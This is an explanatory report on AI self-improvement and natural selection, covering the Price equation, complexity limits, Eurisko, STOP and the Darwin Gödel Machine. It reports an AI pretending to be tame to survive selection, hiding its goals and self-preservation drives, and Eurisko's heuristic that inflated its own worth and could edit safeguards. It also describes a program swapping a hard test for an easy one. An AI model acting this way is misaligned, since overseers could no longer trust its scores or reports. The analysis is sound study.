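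In a talk comparing genetic algorithms with intelligent design by engineers, Tyler noted that an intelligent agent can always choose to use a genetic algorithm, or any other method, if it suits the problem. A genetic algorithm can't switch to reasoning about the problem instead. A self-improving program may therefore well use blind trial and error for some of its work, and finding random mutation in its code would not show that the whole process was natural selection.

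### Selection and transmission

An equation from evolutionary biology, published by George Price in 1970, makes one part of the comparison precise. It divides any change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to some members leaving more successors than others and a part due to successors differing from their parents. This report applies the equation to self-improving agents as an illustration, and no one made that argument in the 2008 debate.

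Give each agent a score z. Let w be the number of successors it leaves, and Δz the average difference between its successors' scores and its own. With a bar for an average over the population, the change in the average score is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

The first term is selection, where Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z and is positive when agents with higher scores leave more successors. The second term is transmission. E is an average over all the parents, and an agent with many successors counts for more in this term.

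Take four agents with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. Suppose the top two leave two exact copies each and the others leave none. The new scores are 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the average has risen by 1 to 3.5. The number of successors per agent is still 1 on average, so the covariance is the average of w × z minus 1 × 2.5:

(0 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 4)/4 − 2.5 = 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.

The copies are exact, so Δz is zero and the whole gain comes from selection.

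Suppose instead that each agent builds one successor that scores 1 higher than itself. The new scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, which again average 3.5. Every agent left the same number of successors, so the covariance is zero and the whole gain comes from transmission. No family line died out, and the worst agent's line improved as much as the best one's.

Random changes usually do harm, so both selection and transmission would affect the average score in a population of Mahoney's duellists. Suppose the top two agents leave two copies each, as before, but one copy in each pair loses a point. The new scores are 3, 2, 4 and 3, which average 3. Selection raised the average by 1 and transmission lowered it by 0.5. If random changes did more than twice as much damage, the average would fall even though the best agents always won.

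The selection term must be zero in a population of one, because there are no other members whose reproduction could differ. A single program that rewrites itself, such as a Gödel machine or a lone seed AI, can therefore improve only through transmission. In this sense, self-improvement can clearly differ in kind from natural selection, which requires differences in reproduction.

But the difference depends on what we count. Suppose a program that scores 2 writes three drafts of a successor, which would score 1, 2 and 3. It tests them privately, keeps the best and deletes the others. If we count only programs, one program left one successor, so the whole gain of 1 comes from transmission. If we count drafts, their average score was 2 and only the one scoring 3 survived, so the whole gain comes from selection. Even the Gödel machine runs many small programs that write proofs, most of which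 find nothing useful.

The equation is also the same whether a breeder or a hard winter does the selecting, because it includes only the numbers of successors, not the reasons for them. It can be used to distinguish a population that improves through deaths from one that improves through redesign, but not to answer Mahoney's question about who sets the test.

### The trouble with choosing one's own test

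When Mahoney asked for a parent with sole authority over the test, he did not ask where the parent would get its standard.

A new program has no preferences until something gives it some. If it chooses test A because A serves goal B, then either B came from outside or the program chose B to serve some goal C, and so on. The first goal must come from a designer, from past selection or from chance, so if an agent has to be the original source of its test, nothing can improve itself. Anyone who built Mahoney's chess duel would have to make the first agent care about winning at chess. Likewise, parents who used genetic engineering to give their children larger brains, one of Mahoney's examples of self-improvement, would be acting on wishes that evolution and their upbringing had given them.

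A weaker requirement is that the agent can revise an existing test. The danger is that it will make the test easier. Suppose a program scores 60 percent on a hard mathematics exam, and months of work would raise this to 65 percent. It could also replace the exam with one on single-digit addition and score 100 percent immediately. If the program's only goal is a high score, it should switch exams. If its goal is mathematical ability, it will keep the hard exam, but then mathematical ability is the real test and the program has not changed it.

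An agent with complete freedom to change its test has a reason to keep a demanding one only if it relies on some standard that it did not revise. The Gödel machine relies on such a standard, since it evaluates any new utility function by the old one. Relying on the old function also preserves the designer's mistakes, such as a one-second trial that rewards tall animals for falling over.

A sensible compromise is to let the agent change how it measures progress but not its goal. For example, a program whose goal is to play good chess could detect that it always beats its usual opponent and look for a stronger one. People routinely do the same when an exam becomes too easy.

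Even when programs fully control the design of their successors, the environment still affects which kinds become common. Suppose a large population of programs is half careful and half hasty, and each program builds its own successors and rejects any that don't share its style. Hasty programs earn money a little faster and can afford 10 percent more copies in each round. After 50 rounds they outnumber the careful ones by about 117 to 1, even though no careful program ever accepted a hasty successor.

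Self-improvement and natural selection can therefore operate at the same time. Planning may explain how each program differs from its parent, while selection explains which kinds become common. Mahoney treated the two as mutually exclusive when he wrote that intelligence would be strictly evolutionary if self-improvement were impossible. The example suggests that intelligence could be partly evolutionary even if self-improvement is possible.

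### Blind selection and domestication

Boudry and Friederich were answering an argument of this sort from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who claimed in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. He relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out as sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, companies keep some and drop others, and new systems copy features of old ones. Since evolved animals tend to put their own survival and reproduction first, Hendrycks expected the same of AI.

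Boudry and Friederich objected that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The conditions don't specify where variants come from or why some do better, so they can't show whether selection will favour selfishness, which depends on what the selection rewards.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich described evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees, a framework they took from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, changes are small and undirected, and organisms inherit from a few parents. In AI development, engineers can make large changes at once, and companies copy ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. The most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process. Boudry and Friederich thought that deliberately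 selecting what to keep matters more than deliberate variation.

That ranking is reasonable for predicting motives, but not for predicting speed. Greyhound breeders knew nothing about DNA and still got fast dogs, because they could recognise speed. Breeders' lack of understanding made the work slow and sometimes caused unexpected harm, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich used such cases to argue that people can deliberately select AI systems without understanding how they work inside.

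Boudry and Friederich defined domestication by control over reproduction. Dogs are domesticated because people largely decide which ones breed, while most house cats choose their own mates. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich considered AI domesticated when they wrote. They did not mean that it was safe, since breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose and an army could likewise develop dangerous AI weapons.

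Competition between companies complicates the comparison, since a market can produce results that nobody intended. Hendrycks expected competition to reward companies that give their AI systems more autonomy. Boudry and Friederich answered that competition has made flying safer, because passengers and regulators demand safety. They noted that security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of the airline Pan Am. They admitted that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand.

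An AI might also understand what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich replied that such pretence seems to presuppose the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. This answers Hendrycks but not Omohundro's earlier argument that an AI will tend to protect itself because survival helps with almost any goal. An AI could therefore hide its intentions to pursue a goal that isn't selfish, and selection would then favour the systems that hide them best. Boudry and Friederich deliberately left Omohundro's argument aside.

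If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed freely. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that natural selection among feral AI systems could be very dangerous. But copying alone would not produce natural selection. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't evolve, because their copies contain no useful variation.

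Boudry and Friederich thought that an AI outside human control might still escape blind selection. A self-improving AI would decide which features to develop, keep or remove, and they saw no reason to expect its choices to be blinder than a breeder's. They asked why a superintelligent AI would submit to a "bumbling process" that it could replace with design.

If many AIs compete, each could plan its successors well and still have no control over which lines prosper. An AI with no rivals might not have this problem. Competing AIs could avoid it only if they agreed to limit competition or if one of them became strong enough to stop it. Tyler expected something like the second outcome. *Self-Directed Evolution* predicted that global cooperation would eventually produce a single large organism with no competitors, which would continually reinvent itself and do much of its trial and error in simulation.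 This organism could in principle adopt any goal, but Tyler guessed that it would probably keep much the same aims as the evolved system before it and use the available resources to expand as rapidly as it could.

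## Whether a program can build a more capable one without outside information

Tyler's imagined organism would do much of its trial and error in simulation. A simulation contains only what its designers put into it and whatever follows from that, so it is unclear how much a program could learn there. When Mahoney asked SL4 for a model in June 2008, he listed two reasons to think that a program could gain nothing by computing alone. One was that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer, "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". The other was that an agent able to build a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

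### Algorithmic complexity

The algorithmic complexity of an object, often called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff arrived at this idea independently, according to the Talk.Origins Archive, a website about evolution and creationism.

Three strings, each a million digits long, can need programs of very different lengths to produce them. The first repeats "01" half a million times, and a program of one short line can print it. The second is the first million digits of pi. It looks random, but a program of a few hundred characters can calculate it. The third records a million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string will produce it, because there are far fewer short programs than million-digit strings. Fewer than one in a million such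 strings have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

The exact length depends on the programming language, but changing languages adds at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. Running time does not count, so the program for pi would have the same length even if it took a billion years to finish.

Complexity in this sense differs a good deal from the everyday meaning of the word. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that the entire history of the universe might have a complexity of about 500 bits, if a program needed only the laws of physics to generate it. The Earth alone would have a far higher complexity, because a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where to find it. He compared this to giving directions to a grain of sand instead of to a city.

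### De Blanc's machine with a model number

Mahoney's first objection is false as he stated it. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample, which McCabe quoted in his reply to the list. In it, a machine builds a copy of itself but makes the model number stored in the copy's memory one higher than its own. Machine 1 builds machine 2, machine 2 builds machine 3, and so on forever.

1. Let K be the complexity of machine 1.
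2. There are only finitely many programs of K bits or fewer, so only finitely many machines have complexity K or less.
3. The numbered machines are all different and there is no last one, so some of them must have complexity greater than K.
4. Let N be the lowest model number with complexity greater than K. Machine N − 1 then has complexity K or less, and it builds machine N.

So machine N − 1 builds a machine more complex than itself, but only slightly more complex. McCabe pointed to the theorem that gives the correct limit. For any program that finishes,

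complexity of output ≤ complexity of program + complexity of input + c,

where c is a small constant. The reason is that "run this program on this input" is itself a way to produce the output, and c is the length of that instruction. Machine N − 1 takes no input, so machine N can exceed it by at most c.

McCabe did not think the limit mattered much for artificial intelligence, because complexity does not measure usefulness. Describing a billion identical PCs takes only about 30 bits more than describing one, to specify the number, yet the billion PCs can do vastly more work. He added that a limit on machines without input is moot, because any real device receives enormously complex input.

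### Mahoney's formal model

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* summarises a 2010 version of the paper that Mahoney drafted in September 2008. The programs in Mahoney's paper receive nothing from outside except a number t, which is both their input and their time limit. This follows his informal condition that an improving agent should use only information that was available at the start.

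- A goal is a function G that gives each natural number a score, which can be any real number. A computer can encode any output as a natural number, so G can score any output.
- P(t) is the number that program P outputs when it runs on input t for t steps. If P has not finished by then, P(t) is 0.
- P has goal G at time t if it scores higher at some later time and never scores lower at any later time. In symbols, G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)) for some t′ > t, and G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for every t′ > t.
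- For Q to improve on P, both programs must have goal G, and Q's scores must compare well with P's over time. On the most natural reading, Q scores higher at some time and P never takes a permanent lead.
- An improving sequence is an endless series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each improves on the one before.
- P₁ is a recursively self-improving program if every program in such a sequence outputs the next one when it receives the special input −1. In symbols, Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i.

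Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, adopts the last two definitions and gives the example of a program that looks for large prime numbers within t steps. If a prime scores its own value and anything else scores 0, a program that reaches 101 after 5,000 steps and keeps finding larger primes with more time has this goal. A program that always prints 7 doesn't, because extra time never raises its score. If a new version reaches 101 in 1,000 steps and stays ahead from then on, it improves on the old one. The program might look for such versions by varying its own code and testing the results at several time limits.

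Mahoney's definition of a goal also removes the problem he found in the chess duel, that the agents might eventually solve the game. Once a program reaches the highest possible score, more time cannot raise its score, so by definition it no longer has that goal.

But very simple programs also satisfy the definitions. Let the score be the size of the output, so that G(x) = x. Let program Pₙ multiply its input by n and print the result, except that when given −1, it prints its own code with n increased by one. On input t, with enough time to do the multiplication, P₁ prints t, P₂ prints 2t and P₃ prints 3t. Each program improves on the one before it, without end, so P₁ counts as recursively self-improving. It is essentially de Blanc's machine, except that the model number now affects the output. Definitions that include such programs evidently leave out most of what people meant by self-improvement.

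### Why a million generations add about 20 bits

The main result of the paper, as Yampolskiy reports it, is that the complexity of the nth program is at most of order log n. The proof is short. Nothing enters the system after the start, so anyone can recreate Pₙ from three things:

- the first program, P₁
- the number n
- a fixed loop that runs the current program on the input −1, replaces it with the output, and does this n − 1 times.

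Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and a few more bits are needed to mark where the number ends. If K(P) stands for the complexity of P, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

From the millionth program to the billionth, log₂ n rises from about 20 to about 30, and the next term rises from about 9 to about 10. K(P₁) and c do not depend on n, so for large n the bound grows like log n. This holds under any definition of improvement, because the proof uses only the fact that each program outputs the next.

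De Blanc's argument sets a lower limit on how complexity grows. If the programs are all different, their complexity must eventually exceed any fixed number, though it can rise extremely slowly.

Yampolskiy concluded that a self-improving program could gain only a very limited amount of knowledge in practice. Alongside this result, he mentioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that the returns from investing intelligence in more intelligence might be logarithmic. But Yudkowsky's logarithm would apply to the growth in what a system can do, while Mahoney's applies to the growth in the length of its shortest description. In the multiplication example, the millionth program scores a million times as high as the first at any time limit long enough for both, but its description is only about 20 bits longer, plus the overhead.

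The limit also holds only if the programs receive no outside information. If one of them takes a photograph with a million pixels, each containing one bit of random noise, the photograph adds about a million bits. That is 50,000 times the 20 bits from a million generations of redesign. The noise is useless, which tends to support McCabe's point that complexity is the wrong thing to measure.

### Rewriting code and processing data

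Mahoney's model illustrates why Denis found no real difference between a program that rewrites itself and one that processes data. Suppose a fixed program R stores a copy of P₁ as data. Given t steps, R spends half of them producing P₂, P₃ and so on, as far as it can get. It spends the other half running the latest version and prints the result. R never changes its own code, but it gives better answers when it has longer to work, as long as the later versions are good enough to make up for the time spent producing them.

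Mahoney's definition of having a goal requires only that, so he had to concede Denis's point. The concession means that self-rewriting has no special status, but it could still be useful. If self-improvement within a closed system is just a long computation, its value depends on what long computations can achieve.

### Skill from computation alone

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind described in 2017, is good evidence that programs can achieve a lot without outside information. It learned the board game Go from the rules, without studying any human games. Its neural network suggested moves for a given position and estimated which side would win. A search procedure used these estimates to look several moves ahead, and it usually found better moves than the network had suggested. The program played against itself using this search, then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had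 chosen and the winners of the games. The better network then improved the next round of searching.

AlphaGo Zero began with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The trained network contained millions of adjusted numbers, but its algorithmic complexity may have been hardly greater than the original program's. If all the random choices came from a formula, anyone could recreate the network from the original code and the number of games, which takes 23 bits to write. DeepMind trained it on many processors at once, and unpredictable differences in their timing would add some information, but none about Go.

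AlphaGo Zero's designers chose its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, so the program was not recursive by Yudkowsky's standard. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules fully describe the game and determine who has won. Still, AlphaGo Zero went from random play to defeating a program that had beaten a world-class player, with almost no increase in algorithmic complexity. The log n bound therefore can't be a useful limit on skill.

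Mahoney had considered something like this in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, a message to the AGI list that asked whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge. He guessed that the smallest workable program would need to describe its own hardware or programming language and include some model of its environment, whose complexity he did not know. For Go, that model consists only of the rules.

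*Complexity and Intelligence* applies the same point to an extreme case. Yudkowsky imagined a program a few hundred bits long that simulates a universe, in which creatures evolve, do science and build a civilisation across many galaxies. Running the program again would reproduce all their knowledge, so by definition the civilisation has a complexity of only a few hundred bits. A single human brain has far more, because its description must include the accidents that made it that particular brain. It would be odd to conclude that the brain is more capable than the civilisation.

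### What a sealed program cannot find out

One theorem does link complexity to mathematical ability. If a program can correctly determine, for every program of up to N bits, whether it will ever stop, then N can't exceed the solver's own complexity by more than a small constant. Some people had inferred from this that a program must take in outside information to become better at mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that the inference is backwards. Greater complexity is necessary for solving more of these problems, but not sufficient. For example, a program that stores a long list of coin flips becomes much more complex without getting better at anything.

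He also argued that observing the world would seldom help with mathematics, because a sealed program with unlimited memory could write out every possible experience and its own reaction to each. His exception was a light in the sky that happened to flash the correct answers about which programs stop. He thought that only an observer built to trust such a light could use it. That seems too strong, because an observer could ask the light yes-or-no questions whose answers spell out a proof, check the proof, and come to trust the light after enough such proofs had turned out to be valid.

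Yudkowsky was also wrong about one limit. The size of a Turing machine is its number of states, which are roughly the lines in its table of instructions. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine could determine, for every machine with up to 50 states, whether it eventually stops. Such a machine exists. It can use the 50-state machine that runs longest before stopping as a clock, and run it alongside the machine being tested. If the tested machine is still running when the clock stops, it will never stop.

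Nobody knows which machine holds the record, and no general method can identify it. Its description would take fewer than a thousand bits, so here a small amount of information would be more useful than a practically endless computation. Ordinary observation of the world seems unlikely to supply that information.

A program's lack of facts about the world is a more practical limit. If someone flips a coin in another room, a program can't work out how the coin landed, and neither can any successor it builds. A program that designs medicines needs to know how patients respond to them. It may be able to learn much more from the data it already has, but at some point it will need new observations.

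A more recent version of the complexity argument doesn't account for how much a program can do with existing data. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes this version from the Twitter user @atroyn, who defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions. He argued that a program must be more complex to predict more of the world, and that no program can output one more complex than itself. He concluded that no program can output one more intelligent than itself.

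The claim about prediction is mistaken. A comment on the post describes two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them, and the other uses a parabola. If each measurement is a time and a height, and each number takes 20 bits, the measurements take 4,000 bits. The parabola needs only the starting height, the starting speed and the strength of the Moon's gravity, which take 60 bits, plus a short formula. It predicts the ball's height better, particularly after the last measurement. The first program could discover the parabola by analysing its measurements, and so build a simpler and more accurate successor with no new information.

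Other commenters defended the argument by assuming that the first program is already the shortest with its level of accuracy. In that case, a more accurate program can't be shorter. But people are very unlikely to write the shortest possible program. Even if they did, that program might take a thousand years to make a prediction, and a successor that made the same prediction in a second would be a great improvement.

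### Would the builder already be as intelligent?

Mahoney's other objection was that an agent able to build a more intelligent one would already be that intelligent. This objection also goes wrong in its treatment of time. Yudkowsky mocked it as the idea that Einstein's mother must have been an excellent physicist. The comparison is a little unfair, since Mahoney was talking about an agent that can reliably produce a more intelligent one. Einstein's mother did not design her son, and he learned physics from other people.

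Yampolskiy turned the objection into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program R cannot solve a certain problem.
2. R modifies its own code, and the modified version solves the problem.
3. The modification could be part of a procedure for solving the problem, and R carried it out.
4. So R could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the first step.

Whether this argument works depends on what "cannot solve" means. Suppose R would need 1,000 hours to solve a scheduling problem with its present method, but could spend 10 hours finding a method that solves it in one. If R has unlimited time, it can solve the problem, so the first step is false and there is no contradiction. If the deadline is five hours, the first step is true, because R would need 11 hours to find the better method and use it. The modified version can meet the same deadline the next time a problem of this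 kind comes up, but the fourth step does not follow, since R itself needed more than five hours.

The new method also soon saves more time than the redesign took. With a hundred such problems, the old method takes 100,000 hours, while redesigning first takes 10 + 100 × 1 = 110 hours. R was "already that smart" only if we ignore time limits, which matter to anyone who needs a schedule.

This reply leaves open whether R can find a better method. Yampolskiy gave several reasons for doubt, including Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has an interesting property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. As he acknowledged, this does not rule out testing programs that someone designed for a particular purpose. Similarly, an engineer can be sure that one bridge will stand without a method for checking every possible structure.

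He also noted that having the best solution to one problem may not make a slightly different one easier to solve. Suppose a delivery company knows the shortest route through 50 towns and then adds a 51st. In the worst case, finding the new shortest route is still a hard problem of the same general kind. But if a decent route is enough, the company can usually get one within seconds by fitting the new town into the old route.

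Yampolskiy suggests, less convincingly, that intelligence might obey something like the conservation of energy, which would make building a more intelligent program as impossible as perpetual motion. But no known law conserves intelligence, and a program that redesigns itself does use up computing time and electricity.

His most interesting worry is that a system may be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. A program might fully understand its own code at first but lose that understanding as the code grows, if the code gets harder to understand faster than the program gets more intelligent. He added that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result. That would matter if the system had to simulate all of itself at once, but a programmer can speed up a sorting routine without keeping the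 rest of the program in mind. The squirrel example is harder to dismiss, because a system may have to reach some minimum level of ability before it can improve itself at all.

### Hall and the "bootstrap fallacy"

A year before the SL4 discussion, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had asked in *Self-improving AI* (2007) whether there is a level of ability at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. He called this universality. Many AI researchers thought there was no such level, and called the belief in endlessly self-improving machines the "bootstrap fallacy".

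Hall did not think greater speed would make an AI universal. He estimated that ten years of hardware improvements would let a human-level AI work 1,000 times as fast at the same cost, completing a college course in ten minutes and a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But a program that can learn only certain kinds of thing would still have the same limit and would just reach it sooner.

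He took three arguments for the fallacy seriously. One was that every known animal reaches a ceiling. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and people don't experience runaway growth in intelligence either. Another was that half a century of attempts had failed. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, had already listed self-improvement as a topic. Since then, programs that learned from experience had done so only within narrow areas, and general ones had "learned" only when people programmed them. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest, but both stopped making progress after promising starts.

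The remaining argument was that any learning system fast enough to use must be limited, because it needs a strong inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. For example, a program that assumes every path is a parabola can learn the path of a thrown ball from three measurements, but it will never learn the path of a bird. A program with a weak bias can learn more kinds of things, but too slowly to be useful.

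Hall pointed to Solomonoff's prediction method, which considers every program that could have produced the data and provably finds any regularity in the data. No computer can run it exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He thought this ruled out any proof that learning machines must stop at some fixed level.

Hall also drew an analogy with living cells. Cells copy themselves, but someone who knew only about factories might have concluded that self-reproduction was impossible, because no factory in 2007 could build a copy of itself. He made a similar argument about evolution. A blind search should have stalled at single-celled life as the number of possible changes grew, so Hall inferred that evolution has some way of narrowing its search as organisms become more complicated. He did not identify it, but a gene that lengthens the legs on both sides of a wolf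 at once has a similar effect.

Hall's evidence about humans was more speculative. He noted that Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans but kept nearly the same technology for 100,000 years, and he suggested that modern humans had acquired a general ability to learn. He also warned that information about Neanderthals from 1992 was already well out of date.

Hall was most convinced by an argument about the scientific community. Individual scientists grow old, forget things and become attached to their theories. The community outlasts them, and when most of its members have the wrong bias, a few others may have a better one. Hall's examples of people who worked against the accepted view included Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move. Scientists as a group can therefore try many strong biases, each of which makes learning fast, without committing to any one. This is a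 good answer to the argument from inductive bias. Hall saw no upper limit on what science can learn, and he concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community has it, though he thought the average person might fall just short.

A few centuries of progress do not show that science can keep improving "without limit". Science also does not meet Mahoney's conditions, because scientists constantly take in information from experiments. Mathematicians come closer, since they can work for years from axioms they already have. Mathematics and games therefore support the case for improvement without outside information better than science as a whole does.

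Hall expected self-improvement to be slower than many people feared. He argued that unlimited improvement takes a whole community of researchers, so one AI with the ability of an average person would not be enough. Developers would have to raise AI systems to the level of research scientists and build many of them. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. He got the order wrong: AI systems became capable programmers while people still drove most trucks. That removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start, but not his argument that unlimited improvement takes a community.

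## Who sets the test in self-improving programs that have been built

Hall thought that two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, had come closer to self-improvement than any others. AM explored mathematics by varying its existing concepts, guided by rules of thumb that Lenat called heuristics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, which stayed the same when the program reached fields they didn't suit. He built Eurisko to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

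### Eurisko's rules about rules

Eurisko stored a heuristic the same way as any other concept, such as a set or a spaceship, so one heuristic could alter another or even itself. Each heuristic had a "worth" of up to 1,000, which rose or fell depending on how useful it had been.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) traces one such change. A heuristic called H12 had worked many times, so a rule about successful operators led Eurisko to make it more general. Eurisko replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR, so that meeting one condition was enough. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it never turned out to be relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. After a trial period it kept two, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. By Yudkowsky's standard this is recursive, if only slightly, because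 the program changed how it would make later changes.

Lenat also had Eurisko simulate evolution. With random mutations, the simulated animals hardly progressed. Eurisko then detected that when a change in one trait had helped, another particular trait had usually changed too, and it made later mutations more likely to alter both together. After that, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. A gene that lengthens a wolf's legs on both sides also changes traits together, but Eurisko stored the connection as a rule that it could inspect and revise.

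Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game whose players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human players entered about 20 large ships, but Eurisko entered 96 smaller ones, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

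Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The game's designers had written the test, and Eurisko found designs that did well on it but were of no use to a navy.

Lenat also did some of the selecting himself. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he deleted heuristics that he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone.

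When Eurisko had more control over its own test, one of its rules inflated its own score. This new heuristic rose almost immediately to a worth of 999, and Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Rules could edit any of the code, including any safeguard, so Lenat finally added a small protected section that they could not change. Another rule recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had written. That rule was among the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

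### Why Eurisko stalled

Lenat's 1983 explanation was based on the language in which the programs stored their ideas. AM defined each mathematical concept in a few lines of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to a short Lisp definition often produces another meaningful concept. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, this happened less and less often.

Heuristics were even harder to vary, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat divided them into many short labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Eurisko then began to find useful variants. It also had to keep inventing new kinds of parts, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

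In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which only 11 were valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. The program occasionally sped up its own code by substituting a faster Lisp function, but whenever it tried to change the code that controlled its overall operation, it introduced bugs.

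A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursion Magic* complained that Yudkowsky had speculated about why Eurisko slowed to a halt while ignoring Lenat's own theory. Lenat had come to think that a program needs an enormous store of common-sense knowledge before it can learn much, and he spent his later career building one, called Cyc. His theory fits the 1983 results fairly well, because Eurisko could detect that a change had failed but rarely had enough knowledge to predict which changes would make sense.

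### Language models that edit programs

A language model trained on a large amount of human writing and code supplies much of that missing knowledge. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) used one to improve a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring rule and asks the model for better versions of the code. The researchers then had the improver work on its own code. In symbols,

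Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L),

where Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. The researchers' scoring rule û rates an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. They expected that an improver good at this would probably also be good at improving itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much larger program in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with coding tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their system consists of coding agents, each made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The agents edit the Python code but not the model.

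The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. From there, the process repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working children have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. An analysis of the parent's test results produces a proposal for one new feature.
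3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds for each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks are changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot tasks are programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent.

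On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. That is a better estimate, because the system had selected its best agent partly for its score on the 50 tasks, and with so few tasks, luck can easily shift a score by six points. The final agents were about as good as the best open-source agents that people had designed by then, but worse than the best closed ones. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

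The agents made changes that a human programmer might have made. The first agent's editing tool could only display or replace whole files. Later agents could view selected lines and replace specific text. They could also attempt a task several times, consider earlier attempts when making new ones, and have a language model choose the best result.

These features also helped in other settings. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the first agent.

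### What happened without self-editing or the archive

To test whether the agents were getting better at making changes, the researchers ran a version in which the first agent made all of them. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off, and this version did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that the later agents were better at making changes as well as at solving tasks.

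Another version had no archive, so each change built on the latest agent that could still edit code. It also did worse, because after a bad change the weakened agent had to write the next one. With the archive, the system could return to any earlier agent or continue from one that had got worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents in a broadly Darwinian way, but it keeps their ancestors available in an archive, and the agents choose their changes by reading and reasoning about code. Natural selection has no such archive. A wolf with a mutation that makes it run slightly worse may leave no descendants to benefit from the mutation later, and its ancestors can't be brought back to breed again.

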